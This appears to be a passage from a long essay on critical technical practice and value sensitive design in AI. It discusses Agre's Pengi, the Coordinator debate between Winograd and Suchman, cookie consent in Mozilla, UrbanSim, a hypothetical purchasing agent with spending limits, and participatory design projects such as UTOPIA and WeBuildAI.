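All this required little machinery. A visual system examined the screen with a small set of operations, such as following a moving object, checking whether two things lined up, or marking the first object in a given direction. To predict where a cube would stop, for example, it started from the cube, moved along the cube's path and marked the first thing it met. The results went to a central system made only of logic gates and wires, with no memory of its own. Its three-bit output set the joystick and the button.

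Agre thought Pengi played slightly better than he did, which meant it won from time to time. Chapman, an expert, used subtler tactics that he and Agre could not describe well enough to build into the program. They had also chosen the visual routines by hand, since Pengi did not learn. The program showed that a machine can pursue a goal without a plan or a world model, at least in a game where it can always see the whole board.

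Matthew Ginsberg, a planning researcher, objected that a program with a ready response to every situation would become impossibly large as the number of situations grew. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman defended activity without plans and pointed out that Pengi had some memory in its visual system, where markers picked out the few objects that mattered. The circuit therefore did not need a separate response for every arrangement of the board.

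Simon, who had helped create the General Problem Solver, and Vera instead argued in *Situated Action* (1993) that symbolic models could account for such activity. They counted a description like *the-bee-I-am-attacking* as a symbol too, because it stands for something in the world. That seems right, but the description still served a different function from BEE-34, and this difference allowed Agre and Chapman to leave out the world model.

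### Agre's own verdict

Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. It had a bird's-eye view of the whole game, as in the diagrams of AI papers. Pengi moved the cartoon penguin around as an instrument but had no real location of its own, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment. Because objects could move, Pengi could keep track of one only by following it across the screen, which served much the same purpose as naming it.

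The choice of a video game had a lot to do with this. Agre believed that the everyday world is benign and orderly, but he and Chapman tested the idea in a game whose characters try to kill the player. He had admitted as much in his thesis, writing, "Your breakfast is not out to kill you." *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) came closer to the original idea with formal tools for describing how habits and conventions make an environment easier to act in. For instance, a cook who always leaves unwashed pans on one side of the sink can see what remains to be done without having to remember it.

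Agre drew on his experience to identify four obstacles to creating an alternative in AI. Researchers struggle to notice all the assumptions behind existing methods. Even when they have a different intuition, they may be unable to turn it into a new technical method. If they succeed, their colleagues can describe the result in the old vocabulary and say it is nothing new, much as Vera and Simon did. Finally, one new method is seldom enough to build a working system. Researchers have to borrow existing methods for the other parts, and using these makes the design more like the approach they wanted to leave.

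Agre at first believed in revolutions but came to think a clean break was impossible. In his view, a researcher trained in AI could no more discard all the field's habits than an American could decide to become Thai. He recommended treating each technical failure as a possible symptom of a deeper confusion, revising the ideas, building again and learning from the next failure. This approach requires critics to take an interest in projects whose premises they consider badly mistaken, which Agre found the hardest part.

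Agre thought other researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively partly because its ideas happened to suit a change in American military strategy. The armed forces had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots, which would have to cope with unpredictable surroundings. The Pentagon's research agency and the AI community soon agreed on the importance of "reactive planning", with little input from Agre and Chapman. The new label even kept the word "planning". This looks like co-optation, although the military had been involved all along. A foundation set up to support military research paid for the first years of Agre's doctorate, and he read much of his philosophy on that grant and later funding from the Pentagon agency. He wondered whether the laboratory had tolerated his odd investigations because they matched what the military was starting to want, and concluded that he could not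 know.

Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, judges Pengi by a stricter philosophical standard. He argues that human existence, as Heidegger understood it, is open in a way that no one can program, so any attempt turns it back into a mechanism. He values Agre more for making AI researchers reflect on their field's hidden philosophy than for a workable Heideggerian machine. He may be right about Heidegger, but an alternative design only has to differ from planning programs in the respect the critics objected to, not reproduce human existence. Pengi largely met that requirement.

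### The Coordinator

Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had built a celebrated early program for understanding English, abandoned AI. He worked with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister who had helped launch Project Cybersyn, a computer network for managing Chile's nationalised industries. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) they proposed a new basis for designing software. They relied on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied the things people do by speaking, such as making a promise by saying "I promise".

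*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) explains how this became a product called the Coordinator. It was built around a diagram of the "conversation for action". One person makes a request, and the other can promise to fulfil it, decline, or make a counter-offer. After a promise, the second person normally reports that the work is complete. The first person then either declares the work satisfactory, which ends the conversation, or rejects the report, in which case the promise stands. Either person may also withdraw along the way.

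The Coordinator applied this diagram to office messages. To ask for something, a user chose "Request" from a menu, typed a message in ordinary language and could add dates for a reply, for completion and for a reminder. The recipient's menu offered the moves the diagram allowed at that point, plus a "free-form" option for anything else. Both could later call up a list of open promises.

The program was not designed to understand the messages. A request might just say "Noon?", which is clear to two people who often have lunch together. Winograd and Flores left the interpretation to people and had the computer keep track of commitments. This was an alternative to the AI of the time, in which researchers were trying to make machines understand such messages. Unlike Pengi, the program was a commercial product, and people used it in sales, finance and general management.

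### Whether its categories disciplined workers

Suchman, who had inspired one alternative design, criticised another, the Coordinator, in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), writing that it brought "an agenda of discipline and control". Research on recorded conversations had found that speakers work out what they mean together, as each responds to the other. The Coordinator required its users to declare their intentions in advance by choosing from a list someone else had made, and it kept a record that others could use to hold them to account.

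Suchman drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied teenagers and their cars. Adults called these young people "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose rules they defined and enforced themselves. Suchman concluded that people use categories both to control others and to resist control, so it matters who draws them up. Flores and his colleagues had written that the Coordinator worked best where users were fairly confident of their position and power. Suchman inferred from this that the Coordinator helped to reproduce an established order. She also cited field reports that users used the features they liked and ignored the rest, and suggested that the product owed its success more to this flexibility than to the theory behind it.

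In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied with the example of his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. This worked until the business grew and he needed proper accounts. Winograd argued that large organisations similarly need standard records of commitments, because people who never meet cannot clear up misunderstandings face to face. He also said that he and Flores had wanted a structure that people would find useful, not a complete account of human communication.

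He nevertheless conceded that explicit categories suit some settings better than others. Software of this kind had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising the work of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that designers can represent people's work successfully only if those people take part, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to them.

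In her reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted that general categories can be useful and that a managerial view is not oppressive in itself. She objected to presenting the managers' view of an organisation's problems as universal, because this hides other people's concerns. She also acknowledged that she had based her criticism on the designers' writings and had not studied the Coordinator in use.

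Bookkeeping is a good analogy for the need to keep records, but it doesn't settle the question of power. The Coordinator tracked what each person had undertaken to do and by when, whereas accounts track money. "Decline" appeared on everyone's menu, but a junior clerk could not choose it as freely as a director could. Winograd's own description of the diagram is the best evidence for Suchman's case. He mentions that someone might respond to a request with "You can't order me to do that!", but explains that this challenge belongs to a separate conversation, which the diagram does not show. A clerk could still type it as a free-form message, but the program would continue to list the request as unanswered.

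But a written record can also protect a clerk from a manager who forgets what he asked for. Which effect was stronger probably varied between offices, and neither Suchman nor Winograd offered a comparison that could settle the question. The dispute did produce a usable requirement, that the people whose work a system records should help choose its categories. By the time he replied to Suchman, Winograd could point to a newer product with a graphical tool that let workers help describe their own workflow.

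### Dreyfus as forecaster and as inspiration

Dreyfus was right about the programs he knew best. Nobody managed to write down an ordinary adult's common sense as a set of rules, and researchers turned to machine learning for most of the abilities he had thought rules could not produce. But his critique failed as a forecast of what computers would be able to do. By 2026, learned systems could converse fluently, interpret photographs, write long programs and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. They acquired much of the relevant tacit knowledge from examples, so Dreyfus's premise about rules, though sound, did not support a general conclusion about machines.

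Dreyfus also considered neural networks, the kind of learning system from which today's language models descend. In the 1990s he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared something like their bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they usually pick out the similarities that matter to people, presumably because people wrote the texts they learned from. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models do not understand or care about anything. That may be true, but his doubt was about what networks would be able to do.

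Their success also weakens one of Agre's arguments. He thought that mistaken ideas about human nature lead to recurring technical difficulties, so critics can use philosophy to predict where a project will get stuck. His argument held up fairly well for planning programs. But the developers of learned systems got past many of the same difficulties by using more data and computing power, without having to adopt Heidegger's account of everyday life. Critics may therefore be right that a project is stuck but wrong about what would get it moving again.

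Dreyfus's critique has held up better as a source of designs than as a forecast. He specified no program, but he helped Agre find the philosophy behind Pengi, and Winograd and Flores also drew on Heidegger. Neither design depended on his forecast that other approaches would fail. Some of the ideas are now familiar from AI agents built on language models. These agents check the result of each action before choosing the next, as Pengi did. Many also write a list of steps and revise it as they go, which is closer to Suchman's idea of a plan than to a fixed program. The resemblance does not prove influence, since engineers could easily have arrived at the same solutions without reading Agre or Suchman.

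### Critical technical practice in machine learning

Agre's method began with the words programmers used. *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025) explains that a programmer can label part of a program "thinking" or "reasoning" without changing anything it does, and that Agre objected to philosophical claims that rested on such labels. In a learned system, the questionable assumption is more likely to be in the data or in the quantity the system predicts than in the labels.

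In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) looked for such assumptions in three products. Clue predicts menstrual cycles, a fitness app adjusts the social comparisons it shows to motivate each user, and the Oura ring classifies its wearer's state of well-being. Like Agre with his notebooks, the researchers drew on their own experience of using the technology and noted where it broke down. They then traced the breakdowns to how developers had formulated the prediction problem. The models favoured regular cycles, treated users as separate from their surroundings, and distinguished sharply between health and illness.

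Their reversal also follows Agre's pattern. They put irregular cycles, uncertain transitions between states, and how people and devices influence each other at the centre. A developer could act on this, for instance by designing an app for users whose cycles vary and testing it with them first. But Zhu and colleagues describe their alternatives as speculation, so they stop before the step at which Agre learned the most, when he discovered that Pengi still had a bird's-eye view.

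They list other researchers who have taken up critical technical practice, including some who used it to audit emotion classifiers with the public, propose a decolonial form of machine learning, or recover forgotten ideas from the field's history. *Abstracted Away* applies similar reflection to the research community itself. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students, analyse sixteen hours of recorded discussion about their own experiences in AI research, including a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. Students had to delete patients whose data lay too far from the norm, and the three realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. They had to discuss how this might harm such patients and then continue with the reduced data anyway. Because a program marked the assignment, they had no way to object.

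Three people's recollections cannot show how common such teaching is, but the example identifies a specific choice that an instructor could change by requiring students to report the model's errors for the unusual patients as well. Raman and colleagues focus mainly on how researchers learn to distance themselves emotionally from the harm they notice. They propose a different way of working, in which researchers pay attention to their discomfort and act on it together with others, but they do not offer a different model.

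Blackwell, who worked as an AI engineer in the 1980s, reports that researchers in human-computer interaction have widely adopted Agre's idea. But he sees a deep division in universities between people who make things and people who criticise them, and he doubts whether one person can be both. By the time Agre wrote that the work requires a split identity, with one foot in design and the other in critique, he had left AI for the social sciences. Even Pengi was a joint effort: Agre supplied most of the philosophy, and in his thesis he thanked Chapman for writing the program.

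## From values to technical requirements: value sensitive design

Agre spent years learning to move between philosophy and programming, and few engineers will do the same. Value sensitive design is a procedure that a team can divide among its members. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical study to build stated human values into a technology. Batya Friedman, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, began developing it in the mid-1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning that became the standard account, defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition is broad enough to include morning tea, but the method is mainly concerned with values that have moral weight, such as justice.

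Value sensitive design should turn a critic's objection that an existing system neglects some value into a requirement that a programmer can meet. Friedman and her co-authors, like Feenberg, believe that the features people design into a technology make some values easier to realise and others harder. They add that the result also depends on what users are trying to do.

The method also considers the values of indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it, alongside those of direct stakeholders, who use it. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often thought about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. Friedman's group met the same problem when it installed large screens in offices without a view and showed live video of a nearby plaza, to find out whether this would refresh the people working there.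 The people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown. The researchers therefore surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30, and found that more women than men were concerned about their privacy, which a study of the office workers alone would have missed.

### Cookies and consent in the Mozilla browser

In a conceptual investigation, researchers identify whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, and define those values carefully. In an empirical investigation, they study the people involved through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build a new one that supports it better. They can begin with any of the three, and should return to earlier ones if they find something unexpected in a later one.

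Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten followed this procedure in their work on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser and read again later. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site the person is visiting, often an advertiser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors about it nor asked for their consent. In a poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

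The conceptual work began with the ethics of research on human subjects, where informed consent has a long history. To be informed, people must be told the likely benefits and harms and understand them. Consent requires that they are competent to decide, are not coerced, have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The researchers then used these five criteria (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement) to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer handled cookies from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, since users could see more cookies and had more ways to refuse them. But neither browser explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer made people decline third-party cookies one at a time, and both browsers still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings.

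To address each failure, the group added a feature to Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for others. Users could ignore the sidebar or click on an entry to read about that cookie and manage it immediately.

Trials with users then led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their original definition. People who face constant requests for consent stop paying attention and accept or refuse out of habit, so a browser can satisfy the first five criteria and still not obtain meaningful consent. Cookie banners on European websites are a familiar example of such requests.

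The cookie project produced a clear specification and working software, which the researchers released as an add-on. The project probably had little effect on the original problem. The researchers could rewrite Mozilla because its code was open, but Microsoft still chose the default settings of Internet Explorer, and websites still had an incentive to collect data.

### UrbanSim and values in dispute

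UrbanSim is a computer simulation that forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as a new railway line or a limit on building outside the city. Most browser users could agree that consent was good, but UrbanSim's users had no such shared goal. Some of the people affected wanted open space and walkable neighbourhoods, while others wanted room for business or as little government as possible.

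Alan Borning and his colleagues separated the values the software itself would support from those its stakeholders held. They committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left stakeholders to argue about everything else using a large set of indicators, such as the area of farmland lost each year or the share of journeys made by public transport. Stakeholders could pick the indicators that mattered to them and compare the forecasts.

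Fairness between kinds of transport required a finer grid than a model of car traffic needs. Walking trips are too short to show up in a model that divides a city into fairly large areas, so a coarse model would have favoured drivers without anyone intending it. For accountability, the team published its code and tested the model against historical data. Starting from 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, the model forecast where jobs would be in 1994, and the forecast correlated closely with the real pattern (0.917, allowing for errors of one 150-metre cell).

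The designers leaned towards environmental protection. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) reports that the designers scheduled regular design reviews to make sure economic development got equal treatment. Even so, indicators only help people compare the scenarios that somebody has chosen to run. If nobody asks for a scenario without the new motorway, officials cannot compare it with the others.

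### From a value to a requirement

The cookie researchers used good judgement to get from the value of consent to the design of a sidebar. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of engineering at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to make such steps visible. In slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, he distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide action in a particular setting. Specification produces a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes his example of housing for chickens. Animal welfare is the value, enough living space is one of the norms, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement.

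Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and together the norms must be a sufficient response. Designers then turn each norm into requirements by specifying where it applies, what exactly it aims to achieve and by what means. Each requirement serves a norm, and each norm serves the value, so a critic can ask what any feature is for and challenge the answer.

Suppose a company is designing a personal AI agent that buys household goods. Users of an earlier version complained that they learned of some purchases only from their bank statements. The designers decide that the value at stake is users' control over their own money, which they define as deciding what the agent buys in their name and being able to reverse a mistake. They derive two norms. The agent must not spend more than the user has agreed to, and the user must have a real chance to cancel.

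A programmer can't test either norm yet, so the designers add numbers to both. The agent must ask the user before any purchase above €40, and it may spend no more than €200 a month without asking. The payment service enforces both limits, so a mistake by the language model cannot override them. If the seller does not offer free returns, the agent sends the user a message with a cancel button and waits 30 minutes before placing the order.

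The test of sufficiency now reveals a gap, because a subscription at €9 a month stays below both limits and may run for years. The designers decide to count a subscription at its cost over twelve months, in this case €108, so the agent has to ask.

The hierarchy does not prove that €40 is the right figure. Someone on a tight budget might want €10, since one unwanted purchase could mean a late electricity bill. But the hierarchy shows where the disagreement lies, because this person accepts the value and the norm and disputes only the number. Changing the number would not satisfy a critic who rejects the definition of control, arguing that it ignores how sellers influence what the agent recommends.

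### Settling conflicts with dams and flows

Control also conflicts with saving time and attention, which is why people wanted the agent. Suppose a typical household in a trial makes 40 purchases a month, 34 small ones that cost a total of €170 and six above €40. An agent that asks about every purchase interrupts its user 40 times, while one that asks only about purchases above €40 does so six times. Some people will find even six too many, and others will want to approve every purchase.

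The "value dams and flows" method narrows design options in two steps. Designers first discard options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders find appealing (the flows). Researchers have applied it to security for implanted heart devices, which must keep strangers out but let doctors in during an emergency. They showed patients mock-ups, including a bracelet printed with the device's password and a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light, and dropped the approaches that patients found objectionable.

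Suppose the designers of the purchasing agent survey 200 people, who rate each option separately. Of these, 160 are likely users, and 40 would not use the agent themselves but share a bank account with a likely user.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every purchase | 18 (9%) | 50 (25%) |
| Ask above €40, with the €200 monthly limit | 6 (3%) | 124 (62%) |
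| Let the agent learn when to ask | 16 (8%) | 130 (65%) |
| Never ask, but send a monthly report | 44 (22%) | 90 (45%) |

According to Friedman and colleagues, researchers have set the dam at roughly 7 to 10%, and the right threshold is still an open question. In this example, the choice of threshold changes which design wins. At 10%, only the agent that never asks is eliminated, and the agent that learns when to ask wins with 65%. At 7%, the agent that learns when to ask and the agent that asks every time are also eliminated, and the agent with fixed limits wins with 62%. The designers should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

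The result also depends on which stakeholders the designers count together. Suppose they propose to show everyone on the account an itemised list of purchases, and 12 of the 200 strongly object. That is only 6%, so the proposal passes either threshold. But if all 12 belong to the 40 people who only share the account, 30% of the indirect stakeholders strongly object, perhaps because they don't want a partner to see what they spend on a doctor or a present. Counting each group separately would reveal the problem, and might lead the designers to show only the total spent.

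The method protects minorities better than a majority vote does, but it counts objections without examining the reasons for them. People who have struggled with compulsive buying might have the best reason of anyone to fear an agent that never asks, but if they made up 4% of the sample, they would be too few to form a dam on their own.

### Machine learning and AI agents

Haiyi Zhu, Bowen Yu, Aaron Halfaker and Loren Terveen adapted the method to machine learning in 2018, calling it "value-sensitive algorithm design". They applied it to Wikipedia, where groups of volunteers called WikiProjects maintain the articles on a particular subject and need new members. A learning system normally takes its standard of success from past behaviour, which does not show how a community would like to change. A program that accurately predicts which editors would join anyway may be of little use to a group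 that hopes to attract different ones, so defining a good recommendation is a question of value. Zhu and her colleagues brought in the community's knowledge and feedback early, while they could still change the algorithm. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the approach as one in which stakeholders guide critical decisions throughout the machine-learning process.

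AI agents add a difficulty because they act while the user is away. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people wrote on Reddit about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from OpenClaw's first months and used a language model to find first-person accounts. For 73,093 of these, the model recorded which value was at stake, which part of the agent it concerned and whether the agent had met it.

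The agent met the value in 55% of the posts overall, but the rate depended heavily on the topic. Among posts that reported an outcome, it was 68% for those about how well the agent did its task, 35% for those about its cost and 29% for those about the work of supervising it. Many complaints concerned settings that users choose for a task, such as what the agent may spend or access and when it must ask the user. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another had set an alert for heavy use but still could not keep consumption down.

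Ma and colleagues recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, instead of an alert the user has to watch for. They also recommend that the agent start with narrow access, which users can widen. People were content with approval rules fixed in advance, such as one user's policy that no message goes out without human approval. They resented it when an agent asked again about something they had already authorised, or asked in a window they could not see.

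Applying these findings would improve the purchasing agent, although the costs discussed on Reddit were mostly for running the agent, not shopping. The findings support the decision to let the payment service enforce the limit. They also suggest a new requirement that, once a user has approved a weekly grocery order of up to €60, the agent should ask again only if the order exceeds that sum or the seller changes, and should send its requests in the chat the user already uses.

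The study is a limited guide to what people value. The posts came from early adopters, some of whom probably posted many times, and the language model recognised some categories less reliably than others. Ma and colleagues also did not build the safeguards they recommend, and they acknowledge that their data do not show that narrower access would have prevented any incident.

Sometimes the investigation suggests that people would be better off without the system. Kwon and colleagues asked eight Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks, and identified four values in the diaries: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then drew storyboards of four imaginary AI assistants for prayer and discussed them with 21 believers. Many felt that AI's mere presence made prayer less authentic, especially when it took over guiding the prayer. Kwon and colleagues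 conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate design choice. Reactions to storyboards may differ from reactions to a working product, and a Korean service that offers believers personalised Bible verses has become popular. But the study shows that designers can use the method to ask whether to build something, as well as how.

Other projects borrow the method's name for a narrower purpose. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it works. Yang and colleagues studied 240 popular open-source projects and extracted 217 items that a model card might contain, arranged in eight modules. The list is specific enough for a team to use right away, but the scoring system relies partly on how often existing projects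 report each item. Yang and colleagues observe that developers report too much about performance and too little about risks, so a score based on frequency could carry the same imbalance into the new standard.

### How often researchers use the whole method

Far more works mention value sensitive design than practise it. By October 2017, the phrase appeared in more than 3,500 works on Google Scholar. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched for papers from 1996 to 2016 that were explicitly about the method, and obtained 219. Of these, 106 did not carry out any of the three investigations, and 63 only analysed values conceptually. Seventeen developed a technology using all three. Four of the 17 reported going back and forth between the investigations, including the cookie project, which arrived at the criterion of minimal distraction this way.

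The 17 projects were also vague about the difficult steps. Only three described a specific method for identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but Winkler and Spiekermann found only one structured method for resolving such conflicts, called dams and flows. Some teams may have done more than they reported, since conference papers are short and companies seldom publish their design work, but other teams will find it hard to repeat methods that were not described.

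In a 2023 review of almost three decades of research, Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen argued that researchers had neglected technical investigations in favour of conceptual and empirical ones. This is the most damaging gap for a method meant to turn criticism into technology, because a project that stops after the interviews produces another critique. The recent studies of agents and prayer do not close the gap, as neither led to a working system.

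Part of the explanation is probably who does the work. A philosopher or social scientist can analyse privacy or interview patients without permission from anyone who builds software, but changing a product takes engineers, money and access to the code. Inside companies, unclear roles and organisational structures made it hard to put values into practice, according to studies of responsible-AI work that Ma and colleagues cite.

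Researchers in the field are aware of this. At a workshop in Leiden in 2016, they drew up a list of eight "grand challenges", which Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) later published. The challenges include evaluating value sensitive design, getting professionals and industry to adopt it, and accounting for power.

### Which values, and who decides

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. Interviews can establish what people value, but not whether designers ought to promote it, since people may value something unjust. Without a theory, designers also have no principled reason to put one value first when two conflict.

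The 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues had partly anticipated this. It accepts that facts about what people want do not settle what is right, and it draws on theories of duty, consequences and virtue. But it does not say which theory should prevail when they disagree. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) defends this openness with its finding that different ethical theories encourage people to see different things in the same technology, and it recommends using several. This is a good reason to consult several theories when looking for values, but it does not help much with ranking them.

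A better reply is to follow UrbanSim. Its designers made fairness a requirement in advance instead of leaving it to a vote, defended that choice publicly and let stakeholders disagree about the rest. The designers of the purchasing agent could likewise decide that protection from serious financial harm comes before convenience, even if few people ask for it. They would need a moral argument for this, but not a complete ranking of values.

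Friedman's group published a list of values that often matter in computing, such as privacy, trust and autonomy. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that designers who start from such a list may notice only the values already on it, and should first find out what matters to people in their daily lives.

The OpenClaw study suggests how much a list of values can miss. Its researchers used 12 of the 13 values on Friedman's list and added nine of their own after reading a sample of posts. The added values accounted for 60% of the posts and included dependability and affordability, two of the three most common values. The exact share means little, because a different team might have classified some complaints about dependability under trust. But researchers who kept to the original list would have had no obvious place for complaints about cost.

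In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that a list of values can help a team get started and persuade sceptical colleagues that values belong in the discussion, but it is always incomplete and may give some values undue importance. They also describe projects that began with people rather than a list. In one, homeless young people marked on a map where they felt unsafe and wrote stories about how a mobile phone might help. Participatory design goes further by giving such people a share in the decisions.

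Listening to people does not help much if the designer cannot change the system. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, point out that many technologies now depend on platforms and other services controlled by different organisations. They say that how far this limits a designer depends on four things: how decentralised the arrangement is, whether the designer works at its core or its edge, when others can exercise their power, and which of the three investigations those others can influence.

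The designers of the purchasing agent are at the edge if they rent the language model from one company, take payments through another and buy from a large online marketplace. They can set the €200 limit in their own software, but they cannot stop the marketplace from selling the top places in its search results, which may affect what the agent buys. The marketplace can also wait until the agent is popular and then change its terms. Even if the designers identified the right values and interviewed the right people, they may lose control of the result after launch. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) includes continued monitoring as a step in the process, which would reveal such a change but would not give the designers the power to reverse it.

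Defenders of value sensitive design can reply that it has always covered more than software. Friedman and colleagues recommend designing laws, contracts and workplace rules along with the technology. In one project, they worked with a company on software that uses a phone's location, and they wrote an addendum to its open-source licence that protected users' privacy. Such an addendum can bind other developers who build on the code. In another project, a large software company wanted its employees to share knowledge through a common system, and the researchers helped design both the technical features and the management's policy on rewarding contributions.

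In both cases, however, the organisation in control had agreed to take part. The makers of the purchasing agent could ask the marketplace for a contract that keeps paid placements out of the results their agent receives, but the marketplace earns money from those placements and would need a reason to sign.

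## Giving affected people a part in design

In value sensitive design, a team can consult hundreds of people and still make every decision itself. Supporters of participatory design object that this leaves the wrong people in charge. They want the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, to share in the decisions about it. Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where workers had the support of strong unions. AI researchers have since tried it with volunteers and survey panels, who have much less bargaining power.

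### The UTOPIA project

In 1970, computer scientists, social researchers and workers began to examine the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces participatory design to these programmes, which unions and the state sponsored. The early projects mainly helped union members understand computers well enough to negotiate with their employers. But suppliers had usually designed the systems with managers in mind, and the unions could do little more than accept or refuse them. The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, aimed to design a system that the workers would want.

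The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose member unions represented some 120,000 people, started the project when newspapers were replacing manual typesetting and layout with computers. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the German design foundation, the union wanted the new tools to protect and improve the work of skilled graphic workers. A newspaper might otherwise buy software that let untrained staff put text into standard templates. The union wanted tools that relied on typographers' judgement and helped them make better pages.

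About fifteen people took part, including researchers from Sweden and Denmark and experienced graphic workers. The Swedish state-owned company Liber contributed a text and image system it was developing. The project also worked with two sympathetic newspapers, the Social Democratic *Aftonbladet* and the staff-owned Danish paper *Information*.

The researchers first described possible systems in technical diagrams, which meant little to the typographers. They then built mock-ups from cardboard, plywood and paper. An empty box stood for a laser printer, and drawings stood for the screen display. A typographer could sit down and lay out a page while someone swapped the drawings to show the effect of each command. If a step was awkward, the group could change the design in minutes. The typographers could also show skills they would have found hard to put into words.

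The group produced a specification for page layout and image processing, and *Aftonbladet* tried out Liber's system. The system was not a commercial success, and publishers soon adopted cheaper layout software on personal computers. The method was much more successful, and early sessions with users and cheap prototypes are now routine. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker and Ehn, who both worked on the project, call the method its "secondary result" and say it greatly influenced the design of information technology in general.

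Designers could copy UTOPIA's cardboard mock-ups more easily than its union involvement. A company can use the same mock-ups to find out what its workers will put up with, without giving them a say in whether the system should replace them. UTOPIA also depended on a friendly state-owned supplier and on newspapers close to the labour movement. Even with these advantages, it could not keep its product on the market.

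### Design Justice

Few of the people AI systems affect belong to a union that could commission an alternative. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a designer and media scholar, argues in *Design Justice* (2020) that design usually distributes its benefits and burdens along existing lines of race, class, gender and disability, even when designers mean well. Costanza-Chock concludes that the people a design is most likely to burden should lead the work, and adopts the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us".

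The book opens with an airport body scanner. The operator presses a button for male or female, and the machine compares the passenger's body with a standard model for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, explains that the scanner flags an "anomaly" whichever button the operator presses, and a search follows. The people who specified the machine could have caused this without intending to, by building it around two kinds of body and never hearing from anyone who fitted neither.

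Researchers using value sensitive design would also have found this problem if they had interviewed trans passengers. A design team might then add a third button, but trans passengers in charge of the project might ask whether airports need the scanners at all. Design Justice also recommends that designers look for what a community already does well before they propose anything new.

The principle leaves open who may speak for a community whose members disagree, and how a project should combine their views. *Equity Bias* points out that the principle is also hard to follow within the commercial and bureaucratic constraints of large AI projects. A food charity in Pittsburgh had no shareholders or large bureaucracy, so it was a more promising place to try something similar.

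### A food charity's voting models

412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation should go. One dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help but did not know how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthy areas, so the shortest drive tends to take food to people who need it less.

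In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year letting the people involved settle this balance. They recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each participant trained a model of their own judgement, and the models then voted on every donation.

To train a model, a participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last delivery. The program then calculated the weights that best explained the answers. An organisation's score is the sum of its factors, each multiplied by its weight. This is written *β·x*, where *x* lists the organisation's factors and *β* lists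 the person's weights.

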